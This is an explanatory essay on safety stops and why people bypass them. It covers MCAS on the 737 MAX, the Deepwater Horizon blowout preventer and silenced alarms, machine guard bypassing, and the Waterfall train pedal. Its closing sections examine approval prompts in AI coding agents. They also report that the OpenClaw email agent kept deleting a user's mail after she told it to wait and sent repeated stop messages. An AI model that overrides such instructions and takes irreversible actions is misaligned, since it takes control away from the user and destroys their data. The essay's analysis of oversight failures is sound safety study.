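KNKT judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate, and Euronews (2019) summarised its findings as a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. KNKT also documented weaknesses in the crew. According to training records, the first officer had difficulty controlling the aircraft by hand and had failed to identify the right checklist. These weaknesses probably made the outcome more likely, but the airline had passed both pilots as qualified, so Boeing's assumption should have covered them.

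Ethiopia's investigators attributed the 2019 crash to MCAS and the false sensor reading. The NTSB and the French air accident bureau, the BEA, which had read out the flight recorders, objected that this left out the crew's performance. Eleven days after the Ethiopian report, the BEA published its *Safety Investigation into the Accident to the Boeing 737 Registered ET-AVJ* (2023). According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, some of those involved in the investigation believed pilot performance played an even greater role in the accident sequence than the design errors that set it up.

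According to Flightradar24, the NTSB wanted the probable cause to include the airline's failure to prepare its crews to respond as Boeing's bulletin and the FAA's directive described. It also wanted to add that an object, probably a bird, had struck the sensor. The EAIB pointed to electrical and flight-control faults that had begun 18 days after delivery and that a bird strike could not explain. That argument is weak because earlier faults do not rule out a bird strike on the day of the crash. The cause of the sensor damage made little difference to MCAS, since its design allowed one bad reading to trigger it.

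The EAIB's own timeline supports some of the criticism of the crew, who repeatedly tried to engage the autopilot during a stall warning, left the engines at high power and restored the motor's power against the directive. Reducing thrust would probably have made the hand wheels easier to turn. But the false reading also contributed to the high thrust. It caused the flight management computer to stop sending valid commands to the automatic throttle, without any explicit alert, and made the captain's display show a speed below the true value. The overspeed warning then sounded continuously while both pilots were pulling on their columns.

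The House committee's majority staff blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its managers' lack of openness, and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. Boeing's position changed. In April 2019 its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that in some cases the pilots had not completely followed the procedures, but he accepted that Boeing had to remove the risk. After the Indonesian report, Boeing said in a statement quoted by Flightradar24 that it was addressing the recommendations. In November 2021 it accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in an agreement with victims' families and promised not to blame the pilots or the airline in court.

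The criticism of the Ethiopian crew is a fair account of what better-trained pilots might have done, but it is less persuasive as a defence of the design, because MCAS turned a single bad sensor into an emergency. Within a few minutes of take-off, the crew had to diagnose a misleading set of alerts, use the switches at the right moment and control their speed.

### What Boeing and the FAA changed

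The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS. The software now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps retracted. MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabilizer past the point where pilots can hold the nose up with the column alone.

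Comparing the two angle-of-attack sensors is an automatic stop, and it would have prevented MCAS from acting in either crash. On Lion Air 610, the sensors already differed by 21 degrees during the take-off run, more than two minutes before MCAS first activated. The aircraft was also meant to show an alert when the sensors disagreed, but KNKT found that this alert was not available on the Lion Air aircraft.

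The FAA also required simulator training that includes MCAS, and revised the runaway stabilizer checklist. The checklist now includes guidance that slowing down makes the trim wheels easier to turn and that both pilots may need to turn them together, which addresses the problem the Ethiopian crew faced. In December 2022, Congress required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data to the MAX and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. The deadline for refitting existing aircraft depends on when the FAA certifies the largest version, the MAX 10.

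The rules on pilot response have changed less decisively. A US law of December 2020 called for safety assessments to use realistic assumptions about how quickly pilots respond to abnormal conditions. The FAA's revised system safety rule, in force since September 2024, requires aircraft systems to give crews information that enables them to correct an unsafe condition in time, but it does not specify a number of seconds. FAA guidance still allows a manufacturer to assume that the crew will respond correctly if it can show that the task is reasonable and that crews can do it in the time available.

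## The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon (2010)

On the night of 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig working on it. Eleven people died, the rig sank two days later, and the well spilled oil for 87 days. A supervisor pressed the emergency button within minutes of the explosions, but the command never reached the equipment on the sea floor, whereas the cutout switches on the 737 MAX stopped MCAS whenever a pilot used them.

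That equipment was a blowout preventer. BP was in charge of the well, and Transocean owned and operated the rig. The most detailed account of the preventer is *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

### The rams and their triggers

While drilling, a crew keeps the well full of heavy mud, and the mud's weight holds back the oil and gas in the rock. If oil or gas starts to flow into the well anyway, the crew can close the blowout preventer, a tall stack of valves on top of the well. At Macondo it stood under about 5,000 feet (1,500 metres) of water. The drill pipe ran down through the middle of the stack, and a wide tube called the riser connected the stack to the rig.

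| Device in the stack | What it does | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Annular preventers (two) | Squeeze rubber around the pipe, or close an empty hole | Close more slowly than rams, so fast flow can erode the rubber |
| Pipe rams (three, one of them only for tests) | Close around the pipe from both sides | Cannot seal a hole with no pipe in it |
| Casing shear ram | Cuts thick pipe | Does not seal |
| Blind shear ram | Cuts the drill pipe, then seals the well | Cannot cut the thick joints between lengths of pipe |

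The crew could close any of these with buttons on the rig. A separate button, the emergency disconnect, closed the blind shear ram and then released the riser so that the rig could move away. All the buttons depended on cables running to the sea floor.

Two automatic stops did not need the cables. The *deadman* was designed to close the blind shear ram if a disaster cut the rig off from the stack, and the *autoshear* was designed to close it if the upper part of the stack came loose. The deadman acted only if the stack had lost power and communication from the rig, its two control units had lost contact with each other, and hydraulic pressure from the rig had gone. Requiring all three reduced the risk of an unnecessary stop, since damage to one cable would not trigger the ram to cut the pipe.

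### From the first flow to the explosions

The crew were closing the well temporarily so that a production facility could return to it later. A pressure test indicated that the cement at the bottom had not sealed the well, but BP and Transocean staff misread the result as a pass. At 8 p.m. they continued replacing the drilling mud with seawater, which is lighter.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
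| 8:51 | Oil and gas begin to enter the well, according to the Board's simulation |
| 9:08 | The crew stop the pumps to check that the returning fluid is free of mud |
| About 9:10 | They start sending the returning fluid overboard |
| 9:31 | The driller investigates an odd pressure reading |
| About 9:40 | Mud erupts onto the rig |
| 9:43 | The crew close an annular preventer, which does not seal |
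| 9:47 | They close at least one pipe ram, which seals the well around the pipe |
| 9:49 | First explosions |
| 9:52 to 9:56 | A crew member presses the emergency disconnect |

There were strong signs of trouble by 9:10. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failure Analysis Report* (2014) calculates that the well had by then returned about 60 barrels more fluid than the crew had pumped in. The crew missed this, and they could no longer measure the returning fluid once it was being sent overboard. Knight Capital's router also ran without a check comparing what went in with what came out.

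The crew had a detectable sign of trouble at 9:10, 33 minutes before they first tried to close the preventer. In that time the flow grew from about 9 barrels a minute to between 40 and 100, and gas rose past the preventer into the riser, where closing the well could not hold it back. Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit* reports that Bartlit, chief counsel to the presidential commission on the spill, concluded that the rig would have exploded and 11 men would have died even if the preventer had then worked flawlessly. But the Board's engineers thought that a good seal at 9:43 would have let less gas into the riser, making an explosion less likely and less severe.

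The crew had two other ways to limit the damage. They could have piped the flow over the side, but they had left the pipework set to send it to a separator on the rig, which the flow overwhelmed. That setting was normal during drilling, and discharging oil-based mud into the sea could have broken environmental rules. They could also have shut down the engines before the gas ignited, as the engines may have been what ignited it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) found that gas alarms reached the bridge even though the crew had silenced some detectors, but that nobody had trained the bridge crew on when to stop the engines. The decision was difficult because the rig had no anchors and used its thrusters to stay above the well, so without engines it would have drifted while still attached.

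### Who could order a disconnect

Christopher Pleasant, the supervisor responsible for the equipment on the sea floor, told a federal panel that he announced on the bridge that he was disconnecting. The captain replied, "Calm down, we're not EDS'ing", referring to the emergency disconnect system, WWL-TV reported. The rig's chief engineer, Steve Bertone, gave a different account in a sworn statement described in the Associated Press' *Workers describe bureaucracy, technical failures before Gulf rig exploded*. He said Pleasant told him he needed approval first. Another manager tried to give it, but someone else said the order had to come from the offshore installation manager, who was in charge of the drilling operation.

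Daun Winslow, a Transocean manager visiting the rig, remembered the captain asking him whether they could or should disconnect. According to the Los Angeles Times (2010), Winslow told him to do it if he hadn't already, then heard Pleasant say that he had tried and "There's nothing here." The installation manager, Jimmy Harrell, also agreed they had to disconnect. The explosion had injured Harrell, and he was struggling to hear and see.

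Accounts conflict on whether Pleasant waited for approval. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that he had already pressed the button by the time Harrell gave the captain permission. The captain does seem to have waited, and all sides at the 2013 trial generally accepted this, according to Oil & Gas IQ's *Gavels in the Gulf*. The captain may not have needed permission, since gCaptain's *Deepwater Horizon Hearings* reported that command passed to him from the installation manager at the moment of the explosion.

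It is unclear whether the confusion made any difference. The Board's times put the button press three to seven minutes after the first explosion, and the National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) puts it at seven. The control panel appeared to respond normally, but Pleasant determined that the signal had never left it. He also testified that the system had no hydraulic pressure, according to Reuters' *Rig worker recalls race to trigger emergency system* (2010). The National Academies attribute the failure to the loss of the cables in "the explosion or fire". If the explosion destroyed the cables, any press after 9:49 would have been too late, but if the fire did, a faster decision might have released the rig from the well.

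The button would probably have worked before the explosions, but a crew would have had good reason to hesitate. Cutting pipe can damage the ram's blades. Under rules in force by 2012, a crew that had cut pipe to control a well had to bring the stack to the surface, inspect it and pressure-test it, which here would have meant raising it through almost a mile of water. Knight's engineers faced a similar choice between making an expensive stop and spending a few more minutes looking for a cheaper solution.

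A disconnect in 2006 shows how a rule set in advance can make the decision to disconnect easier. A presentation from the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which now regulates offshore safety, describes a rig that was struggling to hold its position against strong currents. The contractor's policy required a red alert when the rig was using more than 80 per cent of its power. One engine went out of service at 8:17 a.m., the load passed the limit, and the installation manager ordered the disconnect at 8:22. The crew had already cut the drill pipe during the earlier yellow alert. They had more warning than the crew at Macondo, because the bad conditions had begun the night before, but the manager also had both the authority to disconnect and a numerical limit for deciding when to do it.

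### Two faulty control pods

Once the explosions had cut the power, cables and hydraulic lines, the deadman should have closed the blind shear ram. Two control units on the stack, the blue pod and the yellow pod, could each do this. Each pod had two computers, and any one of the four was supposed to be able to close the ram on its own.

The blue pod had missing and disconnected wires, which the Chemical Safety Board believes produced a false signal that the pod had lost power and communication from the rig. The pod therefore switched to its 27-volt battery and began checking for a loss of hydraulic pressure, the remaining condition for the deadman to act. This drained the battery before 20 April, so the pod could not have opened its valves to close the ram.

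The yellow pod's fault was in a solenoid valve, which opens when current through a coil creates a magnetic field that lifts a plunger. The valve had two coils, each able to open it alone if the other failed. The wiring made their magnetic fields oppose each other, so when both coils had current, the fields cancelled out and the valve stayed shut.

Each coil received its command from a different computer, and each computer had its own 9-volt battery. Tests after the accident showed that one of these batteries had failed. With one computer dead, only one coil would receive current, and the valve would open because the other coil could not oppose it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that this probably happened on 20 April. In its press release *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed* (2014), the Board said the two failures "fortuitously cancelled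 each other out".

The laboratory evidence for this is good. In tests, the valve stayed shut all but once when both coils had current, and it always opened when only one did. The Board also reproduced the effect by miswiring a similar valve and cutting the power to one coil.

It is less certain that the battery was already too weak on the night of the accident. When engineers ran the deadman sequence after recovering the stack, the ram at first failed to move, and closed only once the weak battery had died during the test. So the battery still had some charge months after the accident. The Board's explanation is that cold batteries deliver less power, and the test took place at about 21°C, while the sea floor was near 2°C. Heat from the electronics may have kept the pod at around 16°C, but the Board calculated that even this was cool enough to affect the battery.

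### How the pipe moved out of reach

The blind shear ram could cut the 5½-inch (14 cm) drill pipe only if the pipe was in the centre of the stack. Investigators found that the pipe had buckled to one side, so part of it lay outside the blades. The ram squeezed that part between its flat surfaces and so could not close completely.

The Chemical Safety Board thinks the pipe buckled because the crew succeeded in closing the pipe ram at 9:47. This sealed the space around the pipe, but the inside of the pipe was still open to the full pressure of the well. Above the ram, the pressure outside the pipe was falling as fluid poured out of the top of the riser. No pipe is perfectly straight, and where a pipe curves slightly, the wall on the outside of the bend is a little longer than the wall on the inside. High internal pressure acts on a larger area there, so it pushes harder towards the outside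 of the bend. Once the difference between the pressure inside and outside the pipe is large enough, the pipe buckles. Engineers call this effective compression. They knew about it from pipelines and well casing but had not applied it to blowout preventers.

Other investigators explained the buckling differently. DNV, the engineering firm that examined the stack for the government, proposed that the flow from the well had pushed the pipe upwards. The National Academies found this physically doubtful and thought it more plausible that the weight of the pipe above the stack had bent it. The Board considered the weight explanation unlikely, because the closed pipe ram would have had to hold up about 178,000 pounds (81 tonnes), and unpublished field experience suggested that it could hold 10,000 to 30,000 pounds. The Board could not rule the explanation out, because BP and the preventer's manufacturer,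 Cameron, did not supply the data it needed.

If the Board is right, a manual stop performed correctly can disable the automatic backup. BP's and Transocean's well-control manuals both advised crews to switch from an annular preventer to a pipe ram, which could cause the same buckling at another well. The Board also calculated that if the annular preventer had sealed at Macondo, the blind shear ram would probably have lacked the force to cut even a centred pipe, because it would have had to close against pressure trapped below the seal.

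### When did the ram close?

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board believes the deadman closed the shear ram within minutes of the explosions. The ram's blades punctured the buckled pipe, and oil and gas flowed again from the well, which the pipe ram had just sealed. The Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Executive Summary* (2016) repeats that the explosion probably set off the deadman.

The National Academies thought it more likely that the ram closed on 22 April, when an underwater robot triggered the autoshear. They argued that if the ram had closed on the first night, it should have briefly cut off nearly all the flow, but nobody saw the fire die down. The Board accepts that video shows the autoshear operating on 22 April, but points out that the ram could already have closed partway.

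*New report on BP oil spill points to faulty blowout preventer procedures* (Mufson, 2014) reports that BP rejected the Board's account, with its spokesman calling it "based on flawed assumptions" that the deadman had worked despite poor maintenance. Transocean, which maintained the stack, had concluded, like the Board, that the deadman worked that night, but it argued that the blue pod had closed the ram and that the pod's battery ran down afterwards. Courts were still dividing the blame between the companies at the time, and each company's version made its own conduct look better.

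The Board's account of the electronics is the stronger one because the Board had the results of a second round of tests, which the National Academies had not seen. These tests corrected a mistake in the first round, in which DNV's equipment powered both coils when the engineers meant to power one, and vice versa. But the Board inferred its account from the condition of parts recovered later, and did not claim that the evidence excluded the alternatives.

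The date matters for judging how much harm the wiring faults did. On the Board's account, the deadman worked and the ram still failed, so perfect wiring would not have sealed the well. If the pipe instead buckled later under its own weight, a deadman without those faults might have closed the ram on the first night, while the pipe was still centred. The National Academies concluded that even then the ram would not have prevented the first explosions, but the rig might have stayed afloat and the spill would probably have been much smaller.

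### Testing the parts that drilling used

Transocean and BP tested the preventer's everyday functions weekly, as US rules required. These tests included closing the blind shear ram, but at low pressure with no pipe in the way. Cutting pipe needed high pressure, which came through a different valve, the miswired one in the yellow pod. No rule required anyone to test that valve or the deadman, or required a rig of this type to have a deadman. A 2003 study for the regulator at the time had warned that if a deadman's batteries, sensors or electronics failed, the first sign would be that it did not work when needed.

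According to the Board, Cameron's factory tests would have caught both faults before the stack went into the sea. Transocean also had instructions for testing rebuilt valves by powering both coils at once. Internal emails suggest that Transocean staff had rebuilt the valve on the rig, but the company could not find any record of a test.

For most of the drilling at Macondo, the rig also used 6⅝-inch (17 cm) pipe, which the blind shear ram could not reliably cut. The crew knew this, and their workaround was to cut the pipe with the casing shear ram first and then close the blind shear ram. They could do this by hand or by changing the settings of the emergency disconnect, but the deadman could not do it, so for those weeks the automatic stop was weaker than the manual one it was supposed to back up.

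Routine tests cannot include cutting pipe, because that can damage the blades. Norwegian industry guidance expects a preventer's sealing functions to fail less than once in 100 uses, but gives no figure for cutting and sealing. For that function, the industry relies on factory tests and the manufacturer's advice.

After the accident, US rules required a deadman on rigs like the Deepwater Horizon. Crews had to test it on the rig and again when they first installed the stack on a well. The blind shear ram also had to be able to cut pipe against the highest surface pressure expected from the well. The Chemical Safety Board objected in 2014 that a test of the whole system could still miss faults like those at Macondo, because the ram closes if any one of the four computers works.

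Suppose each computer has a 1 in 10 chance of being dead, independently of the others. About a third of stacks would then have at least one dead computer, but a test of the whole system would fail only if all four were dead, which would happen in 1 stack out of 10,000. Cameron's factory procedure avoids missing dead computers in this way by testing each one separately. It also removes power and hydraulic pressure in both orders, and the Board found that the blue pod's wiring fault would have made the deadman fire too early in one of these tests.

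The Board recommended that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, add tests of the redundant controls to its standard for blowout preventers. According to Mufson, the institute replied that regulators and the industry had already dealt with everything in the report. BSEE issued a broader well-control rule in 2016, which required subsea preventers to have two shear rams, and amended it in 2019 and 2023. The Board was criticizing the rules as they stood in 2014.

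## Safety devices switched off because they interrupted work

The Deepwater Horizon's crew had deliberately silenced some of the rig's gas alarms, whereas the faults in its blowout preventer were accidental. People usually bypass a safety device because it gives false alarms or interferes with their work, and their managers often know about it.

### The general alarm on the Deepwater Horizon

In July 2010 Mike Williams, chief electronics technician on the Deepwater Horizon, told a federal panel that someone had set the rig's general alarm to "inhibited" because managers did not want false alarms waking people "at three o'clock in the morning" (Reuters, *Key rig alarm disabled before blast*, 2010). He said it had been set that way for a year (PBS, *Oil rig alarm system was disabled before explosion, technician says*). When he reported it, his supervisors told him their orders were to leave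 it alone, according to a press summary (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*). Transocean responded with statements from crew members who had heard alarms, and with part of an April inspection report on the gas detectors.

An inhibited detector still showed gas on the control panel, but it did not set off the alarm that would wake the crew. gCaptain's *Critical Alarms*, an article in the maritime trade press, defends the setting. It argues that the rig did not need automatic responses because it had 126 people aboard, with two on watch on the bridge and others monitoring alarms in the engine control room and on the drill floor. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* adds that crews inhibit detectors in places like the welding shop, where smoke is normal, and cabins, where steam from a shower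 can trigger them.

That is a good reason to silence a detector outside a shower, but the setting made everyone else aboard dependent on the bridge crew for warnings. The U.S. Coast Guard found that the detectors at the ventilation inlets were not set to stop the engines automatically, so the bridge crew also had to decide whether to stop them, which they had not been trained to do. The investigators thought that stopping the engines as soon as the detectors found gas might have prevented or delayed the explosions in the engine room area.

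It is less clear that a general alarm would have saved lives. The 11 people who died were last seen on or near the drill floor or in the mud pits, and those on the drill floor already knew the well was out of control.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when real faults are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of real faults and misfires on 1 per cent of normal cases, and that one case in 10,000 is a real fault. In a million cases, there would be

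100 faults × 99% = 99 true alarms

999,900 normal cases × 1% = 9,999 false alarms

That is about 101 false alarms for each true one. A detector that caught every fault would still give 100 false alarms for each true one, because the ratio depends mainly on how rare faults are and how often the detector raises an alarm when there is no fault. The table shows this for a detector that catches 99 per cent of faults.

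| Real faults | False alarms per true alarm, misfiring on 1% of normal cases | Misfiring on 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 101 | 10 |

Someone who assumes that every alarm from the first detector is false will be right 99 times out of 100. Each false alarm will make them more confident, and they will ignore every real fault it detects.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, studied how 138 students responded to alarms while busy with another task. The share of true alarms was 25, 50 or 75 per cent. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to that share, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10 per cent answered nearly all of them or nearly none.

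If people did the same with the detector in the example, they would answer about 99 of its 10,098 alarms, and on average only one of those would be real. They would therefore respond to about one fault in 100, even though the detector catches 99 in 100. This extrapolates well beyond the 25 per cent that the experiment tested, and students in a laboratory have less at stake than a crew on a rig. The urgency of an alarm also had a modest effect on the response rate.

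False alarms can cancel out the benefit of a warning even when most warnings are right. In one driving experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, an early warning sound that was only 80 per cent reliable still helped people locate a hazard about 400 milliseconds sooner. At 44 mph, a car travels about 8 metres in that time. In a second experiment, some of the errors were false alarms, and equally reliable warnings gave no benefit. The experiments also differed in how often hazards appeared, so false alarms may not account for the whole difference. Uber's fear of false alarms was therefore reasonable, but its solution, suppressing its test car's emergency braking for a second, was dangerous.

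### Guards on German factory machines

Factory machines have guards such as fences, doors that stop the machine when opened, and light barriers that stop it when someone breaks a beam. Workers bypass these guards by removing them or keeping the door switch from detecting that the door is open. German accident insurers have surveyed this practice twice.

For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) sent a questionnaire to about 1,000 workplace safety experts and used a more detailed one to examine about 200 machines. The experts estimated that people had bypassed about 37 per cent of protective devices on metalworking machines, temporarily or permanently. Apfeld gave this figure in *Machine safety* (2012), an article for KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards.

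DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* presents the results of the second survey, which ran from 2020 to 2022. DGUV, the umbrella body for the accident insurers, recruited 839 people at trade fairs and seminars and through journals and social media. Nearly 70 per cent of them were safety professionals. On average, they estimated that people had bypassed the safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines, 17.2 per cent temporarily for certain tasks and 10 per cent permanently. In wood and metal firms the estimate was 39.6 per cent.

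The two headline figures do not show that bypassing has declined, because the first covers devices on metalworking machines and the second covers machines in all sectors. Both are also estimates by people who chose to respond, not counts. In the second survey, 57 per cent of respondents thought bypassing had become less common over ten years, and 19 per cent thought it had become more common.

Respondents most often saw bypasses during troubleshooting (63 per cent), set-up and adjustment (52 per cent) and repair (51 per cent). These tasks often require a worker to watch a moving part closely, which a closed guard prevents. Apfeld explains that many machines have no safe mode for such work, so nobody can set them up without bypassing something. He adds that people also bypass guards on machines that do have a safe mode, usually because the guard blocks their view or slows them down.

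Just over half of the respondents said that a superior had known about a bypass in their company, and 17 per cent could rule it out. One in five had seen the manufacturer's own staff bypass a safeguard during installation or servicing. Some machines arrived with a substitute part for bypassing the guard's switch.

### Removing the reason for a bypass

German law requires workers to use protective devices as intended, which rules out bypassing them, but the practice persists. Respondents in companies whose managers did not tolerate bypasses estimated that 22.9 per cent of machines had one, compared with 33 per cent where managers did tolerate them. Strict managers may therefore reduce bypassing, but most of it seems to remain.

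DGUV also found that 36.8 per cent of respondents in companies that tolerated bypassing knew of an accident caused by a bypass, compared with 17.9 per cent in the others. Part of that gap could arise because people often learn from an accident investigation that a manager knew about the bypass.

KAN's article recommends that manufacturers first design machines that give workers little reason to bypass a guard, then make bypassing harder, for example with coded switches, and finally program the controls to detect it. The survey offers some support for reducing the incentive first. About 45 per cent of respondents said that people frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards such as doors, but only 15 per cent said this of devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less. A trial that gave similar workshops different guards would be stronger evidence, because light barriers may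 also be harder to defeat or be fitted to different machines. Among respondents, 72 per cent chose intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine part, and 67 per cent chose a clear commitment from management.

### When a bypass is reasonable

Most respondents (81 per cent) said that nobody should tolerate a bypass, but 12 per cent would accept one in exceptional circumstances. Some of the others would allow it if a risk assessment had identified another form of protection. It is hard to object to that when a machine cannot be repaired with its guard closed. In that case the manufacturer is at fault, and banning the bypass would only prevent the repair.

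Bypassing a safety device can also be the safer choice when the device itself is dangerous. MCAS was meant to protect the 737 MAX from a high angle of attack, and the Lion Air crew who disabled it on 28 October 2018 landed safely. On the Deepwater Horizon, a false reading could have triggered an automatic engine shutdown and left the rig drifting while still attached to the well.

These arguments support a temporary bypass that everyone nearby knows about, when other protection is in place. They do not support the permanent bypasses found on 10 per cent of machines, which DGUV considers especially dangerous because they can injure people who do not know that the guard no longer works. Nor do they support the inhibited alarm on the rig if, as Williams testified, it had been that way for a year.

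### The pedal at Waterfall

On 31 January 2003, a passenger train derailed at speed on a curve near Waterfall station, south of Sydney, killing seven people. The driver had to keep a foot pedal pressed, and releasing it would cut the power and apply the brakes. This deadman device, like the one on the blowout preventer, was meant to act when nobody could. The inquiry found that the driver had a cardiac arrest and that the weight of his legs held the pedal down, according to a summary on Research Data Australia, a catalogue of research records.

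Nobody had switched off this pedal. Workers bypass guards that take too much effort to use, but the pedal took so little that an unconscious man could keep it pressed. World Socialist Web Site (2004), a partisan outlet, reported the inquiry's finding that managers had ignored warnings about the pedal since 1988. At least three reports between 1992 and 1996 had recommended adding a vigilance device, which requires the driver to press a button at intervals to show that he is alert.

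The trade publication Rail Express lists the pedal among the accident's systemic causes, along with medical standards and training. Its article *NSW State Rail failed to manage safety* reports that the inquiry also criticised the railway for relying on accident trends to identify risks. Accident records could not have shown the pedal's weakness until a driver collapsed with his foot on it.

A vigilance device works by interrupting the driver, so its designers have to choose how often it does so. If the driver had to press a button every 60 seconds, a train at 100 km/h could travel 1.7 km after he collapsed before the device detected it. A ten-second interval would cut this to about 280 metres, but he would have to press the button 360 times an hour. He might well start doing it without thinking, and pressing it would then show only that he was conscious, not that he was watching the track.

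### Approval prompts in coding agents

AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, commonly ask for permission before they act. Each prompt gives the user a chance to stop a harmful action. Most of the actions are harmless, so the user is in much the same position as someone listening to a detector whose alarms are nearly always false.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Most requests deserve approval, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, so they do object to things they have read and care about.

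Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may do better in practice. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces the prompts.

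Independent surveys also found a lot of cursory approval, although they rely on what developers say about themselves. The table lists the main results.

| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?* | 107 software practitioners | 47.7% read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, 20.6% approve by default |
| Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval* | 203 developers | 64% often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review |

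A third of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that checking requests defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Wu and colleagues found that knowing about the danger did not make developers more careful. Among those aware of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than others did. These findings give little reason to expect warnings alone to work, though they do not show that awareness causes carelessness.

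Approval prompts are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, of which 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

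Some developers who approve an agent's requests quickly are still supervising it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69 per cent said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, and 82 per cent were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, where a mistake can do less damage. Approving without reading is defensible in such an environment, as a temporary bypass can be on a factory machine.

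In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most prompts with "auto mode", in which a program checks each action and blocks the risky ones. This removes the main reason for switching the checks off. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to the testers. At Gusto, a company that uses it, about 10 per cent of sessions had at least one block, and some of those blocks may have been unnecessary.

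If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Someone who has seen few prompts that day may pay more attention to these. But even early in a session, Anthropic's testers caught only about one dangerous command in six.

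## The email agent that ignored stop messages (2026)

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, relied on a chat message asking her AI agent to wait for her approval. The agent began deleting her email anyway, and the messages she sent from her phone did not stop it. She had to end the program on the computer that ran it. A chat message is a weaker safeguard than Claude Code's permission prompts, which block an action until the user answers.

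The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Yue ran it on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer. Blogger Simon Willison's *11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot of the chat. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

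At 6:00 p.m. Yue noticed activity and asked the agent what it was doing. She sent "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one labelled a "nuclear option" for trashing everything older than 15 February that it had not marked to keep. Yue ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes a later message in which she told the agent that she could not stop it until she had "killed all the processes on the host", meaning every program it was running on that computer.

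### Compaction

According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction to wait when it compressed its earlier conversation. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so for each step the agent's program sends the model the conversation so far, including the user's instructions, the commands already run and their results. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the conversation nears that limit, the program replaces the older part with a summary, a process called *compaction*.

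Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) and each email the agent reads adds 500. A test inbox of 50 emails would fill an eighth of the window and never trigger compaction. After 400 emails the window would be full, and a summary of perhaps 2,000 tokens would replace everything before it. The instruction to wait, about 20 words long, would remain only if the summary included it.

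Yue wrote that her method had worked for weeks on a "toy inbox", but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. The toy inbox was too small for her tests to reveal the problem, much as the weekly tests on the Deepwater Horizon never used the valve that the deadman needed.

Her explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, since neither the agent's logs nor the summary is public. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent told her it remembered her rule and had violated it. That is weak evidence against compaction, because Yue had just told the agent that it had deleted emails without her approval, and a model can produce an apology from that alone. But models also sometimes fail to follow instructions that are still in the context window, so compaction may not be the whole explanation.

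According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent then saved her rule in a file called MEMORY.md, whose contents effectively survive compaction. The rule is therefore more likely to be in the model's context, but nothing forces the model to follow it.

### Why the messages did not stop the agent

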